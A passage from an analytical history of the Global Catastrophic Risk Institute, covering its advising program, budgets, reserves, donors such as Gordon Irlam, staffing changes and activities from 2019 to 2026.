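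Courtney Tee described most clearly how the program affected a career. Tee had just finished a graduate degree when GCRI offered advice and introductions. About a year after the first call, Tee got a job at a foundation that works on weapons of mass destruction and major political conflicts, and gave much of the credit to the network GCRI had helped build. GCRI published this testimonial and five others on its own website, and all six are favorable, so they show that the program helped some people a good deal but not how often it did.

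To find out, GCRI would need to contact everyone who took part, perhaps two years later, and ask what they were working on. It would also need to estimate what they would have done without the program. The 24 people who responded in 2020 but never spoke with GCRI could serve as a comparison group, though an imperfect one, because some may have lost interest before a call could take place. When GCRI had more applicants than it could advise, it could have chosen some of them at random, which would have made the two groups more alike.

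Even if the program clearly affected people's careers, its effect on the risks would remain uncertain, because it depends on what people do in their new jobs and whether someone else would have done the work just as well.

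## Money, staff and the plans for 2020

By the end of 2019, GCRI had an annual budget of about $250,000. That was nearly 80% more than it had spent in 2018, but half of the $500,000 a year Baum had hoped for. In the 2019 review, GCRI said its reserves would last through the beginning of 2021. It asked donors for up to $1.5 million to expand and keep operating longer.

The request was for $1.5 million, the same as the year before, although Irlam had given $250,000 since then. Baum had broken down the 2018 request, but the renewed one had no breakdown or deadline. At the 2019 rate of spending, the money would last six years instead of the three he had planned. Donors could not tell how much of a gift would pay for new staff and how much would support the existing team.

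### Reserves and a second gift from Irlam

The pseudonymous reviewer's survey of December 2019 reported that GCRI had about $310,000 in cash and pledges and planned to spend about $250,000 in 2020. At that rate, the money would last 1.24 years, or about 15 months, and run out around March 2021. This agrees with the review, although both sets of figures probably came from GCRI. It was not unusual in the field to have reserves for so short a time. The same calculation gave 1.4 years for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was spending 24 times as much as GCRI.

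GCRI may have been better off than this suggests, because Irlam gave it another $250,000 for work on AI in 2020. GCRI announced the gift after publishing the review. Baum linked to both on 20 December 2019 in *Updates*, a log on his personal website, so the announcement came within weeks of the review.

The reviewer's $310,000 may already include this gift. If it does, GCRI had only about $60,000 from other sources, and its statement about reserves relied on a pledge it had not yet announced. If it doesn't, the gift raised the total to $560,000, enough to last into 2022. Neither GCRI nor the reviewer listed what the $310,000 included.

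In the review, GCRI also thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which was new and supports work on humanity's long-term prospects. The fund had awarded GCRI $60,000, according to de Neufville's *September 2019 Newsletter*. The fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) lists a further $30,000 for general support, payable to GCRI's fiscal sponsor, SEE. The fund warned that some grants on the list might fall through for practical reasons.

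Six advisers on that round estimated how much good additional money would do at each organization, and the funders decided how much weight to give each adviser. The process tends to favor organizations that at least one adviser is excited about, so the $30,000 does not show that the whole group rated GCRI highly. The list has no grant to GCRI from the round's other funder, the investor Jaan Tallinn, though he later became one of its largest donors.

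### Who joined the staff

GCRI's main hire in 2019 was de Neufville, who moved from part-time to full-time. He had worked with the institute since 2013 and been its director of communications since 2016. With two full-time employees, GCRI was spending at most $125,000 per full-time worker, compared with about $93,000 in 2018. The true figure was probably lower, since part-time staff also contributed.

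GCRI now had two of the three full-time employees in the 2018 plan, and its reserves covered a little over one year instead of three years. Barrett was still director of research, but not full-time. In the 2019 review, Baum did not mention Barrett or the other senior hire he had been considering.

By August 2019, GCRI had appointed Jared Brown as a special advisor to help with its outreach, mainly to the US government. Brown had previously worked at the Congressional Research Service, which provides analysis to members of Congress, so he knew the audience that GCRI had been trying to reach in 2018.

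### The plans for 2020

Baum planned no major change of direction. With or without new funding, GCRI would continue its AI work, because it wanted to finish what it had begun, and would run another round of the advising and collaboration program. It would do more on the risk of nuclear war if it could raise money for that. Its current funding leads were mainly for work on AI and nuclear weapons.

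GCRI's other plans concerned the organization itself. It wanted to raise more money and hire more people, and said it was already in touch with several who could start if it had the funds. It also wanted to manage its projects better, since it expected a larger team and a more complicated mix of work. Finally, it wanted a better balance between in-depth research, outreach and publishing.

Hardly any of these plans had a measurable target. The fundraising request was for "up to" $1.5 million, which set no minimum. Anyone could check whether GCRI ran another advising round, but not whether it was as large as Baum intended. The balance between research, outreach and publishing was the hardest to assess, because Baum didn't say what the current balance was or which activity needed more time. He could have set a target for the number of papers submitted, which slow peer review wouldn't have affected.

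### How donors shaped the agenda

Irlam's first gift was as large as GCRI's entire 2019 budget, and GCRI could spend it only on AI. When a small institute depends on a gift like this for salaries, its staff have little time for other subjects. The second gift had the same restriction, so AI was likely to remain the main focus in 2020, whatever Baum thought of the other topics.

Irlam wanted AI developers and policymakers to act on the recommendations of technical safety researchers. In GCRI's announcement of the second gift, Irlam wrote that whether people heeded this advice carried "tremendous weight for the future". Irlam's aim fitted GCRI's wish to do more outreach.

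GCRI most wanted money for cross-risk evaluation. It wrote that it would "especially appreciate" such funding, but most funders still preferred to support work on specific risks.

A foundation that works on only one risk has little reason to pay for a study comparing it with others. Suppose a foundation gives only to reduce the risk from AI, and GCRI proposes to compare that risk with nuclear war. The study might show that the next million dollars would do more good if spent on preventing nuclear war, but the foundation couldn't act on that result without changing its mission. A nuclear foundation would have the same problem if the comparison favored AI. Only funders who hadn't yet chosen a risk could use the result, and there were few of them.

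GCRI most plausibly paid for this work with general support, because such funding lets an institute choose its own topics. The $30,000 grant was for general support but equaled only 12% of a year's budget.

### What happened in 2020

GCRI began the year by advertising a junior post for a research assistant and project manager in its *January Newsletter*, which also announced the new advising round. A recent donation had made both possible. GCRI was willing to hire one full-time person or several part-time ones. After a competitive search, it chose McKenna Fitzgerald, who had been director of academic affairs at the Israeli consulate in San Francisco. Fitzgerald was to work first on the AI projects.

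Hiring a project manager was a different kind of growth from the senior hiring Baum had planned in 2018. It presumably cost less, and it met a need that GCRI had identified in the review. It is also the clearest evidence that GCRI followed through on its plan to improve project management.

GCRI also paid some outside collaborators to work part-time for limited periods. It called this a great success, partly because some of the people it wanted were not available full-time. The arrangement suited GCRI because its money came in one year at a time, and a short contract carries less risk than a permanent job. It also let GCRI try people out. Andrea Owe worked under contract on AI ethics in 2020, and GCRI hired her full-time the next year.

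The COVID-19 pandemic made in-person outreach difficult, so GCRI gave talks online. It also contributed to a technical standard on AI governance at the IEEE, a professional association of engineers that writes industry standards, and engaged with the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. GCRI said it was encouraged by the success of its policy outreach, but didn't say what it had recommended to either body or whether they had accepted any of it.

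GCRI seems to have achieved little of what it hoped for in nuclear work. Its report on 2020 includes no grant for work on nuclear weapons and no new project devoted to the risk of nuclear war. Some cross-risk work continued in the follow-up paper on asteroids and violent conflict.

By late 2020, the budget had risen to about $300,000, and GCRI expected its reserves to last through the beginning of 2022. It planned to grow cautiously in 2021, in case the pandemic reduced its funding or made its work harder.

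### Growth to 2021

GCRI's funding didn't fall, and its budget reached about $400,000 in 2021, still less than the $500,000 a year in the original plan. The gifts it announced over three years show that it had received a good deal of money by then. GCRI's *February Newsletter* reported Irlam's gift for 2021, and Fitzgerald's *December Newsletter* reported the one for 2022.

| Announced | Donor | Amount | Purpose |
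|---|---|---:|---|
| December 2018 | Gordon Irlam | $250,000 | AI work in 2019 |
| September 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $60,000 | Not stated |
| Late 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30,000 | General support |
| By 20 December 2019 | Gordon Irlam | $250,000 | AI work in 2020 |
| 2020 | Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb | $140,000 | General support |
| By February 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | $209,000 | General support |
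| By February 2021 | Gordon Irlam | $200,000 | AI work in 2021 |
| By December 2021 | Gordon Irlam | $200,000 | AI work in 2022 |

These gifts add up to about $1.34 million, and GCRI had other donors too, so it came close to raising $1.5 million in three years and may have done so. Baum had wanted three years' funding in advance, but the money came in stages. At the time of each of its reports for 2019, 2020 and 2021, GCRI had reserves for only a little over a year. It used its higher income to increase its budget rather than to make its reserves last longer.

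Irlam provided two thirds of the total. If Irlam had stopped giving in any of these years, GCRI would have lost at least half its budget. The general support from Tallinn and McCaleb made GCRI less dependent on one donor and freer to choose its topics, but it still published only on AI in 2021.

GCRI never announced a full-time post for Barrett. At the start of 2021, he used some of Irlam's money to begin outreach to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency that was writing a framework for managing the risks of AI. He wanted the framework to address catastrophic risks. According to GCRI, this early work went well enough to bring him further funding, which Brown, by then at the Future of Life Institute, helped arrange.

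Barrett did the later work through two other institutions, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker, recommended $300,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for work on AI safety standards. It also recommended a grant to the cybersecurity center. Its announcement didn't include Barrett's name, but the subject and the two institutions match, so the grants may have supported him. If they did, he found funding for a project on one risk, whereas GCRI had been unable to find funding for a general post.

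The IEEE work also continued, with Baum and Owe joining the expert group writing the standard, a set of recommendations on how organizations should govern AI. They hoped the standard would cover catastrophic risks and the interests of nonhumans.

### The team shrinks

De Neufville left GCRI in December 2021, three years after Irlam's first gift made his full-time post possible. GCRI promoted Fitzgerald to deputy director and decided to wait before hiring anyone else. Its core team peaked at five people in 2021 and 2022.

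GCRI announced a shift toward "public scholarship" in its annual report for 2022, meaning it would contribute more to public debate as well as to policy. Late that year, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had funded other work on catastrophic risk, collapsed. GCRI published a statement on the ethics of accepting money from such sources.

When Barrett took a job at the US Department of Homeland Security in late 2024, Baum became the only member of the core team. Baum wrote in GCRI's report for that year that the institute had considered disbanding. He blamed part of its difficulties on funders' preference for work on specific risks, as he had in 2018, but he took "full responsibility" for its size and said GCRI could have done many things differently. The report doesn't give GCRI's budget or reserves.

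GCRI has continued to publish. It launched a new website in May 2025 and a YouTube channel that October. In March 2026 it published a collection of articles by outside experts on how to promote world peace. The latest dated GCRI work on Baum's website is an August 2026 report on how militaries affect global catastrophic risk, including through research, environmental damage and disaster management. Baum wrote it with four colleagues with backgrounds in military affairs and international security, so GCRI can still assemble a team for a project.

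Baum has also changed his mind about outreach. For much of his career he gave politically neutral advice directly to officials, but in July 2026 he wrote that this approach leaves ordinary citizens out of policymaking. He now thinks experts should help citizens organize and press for change. His examples include the 1980s campaigns for nuclear arms control, which he believes helped end the Cold War.
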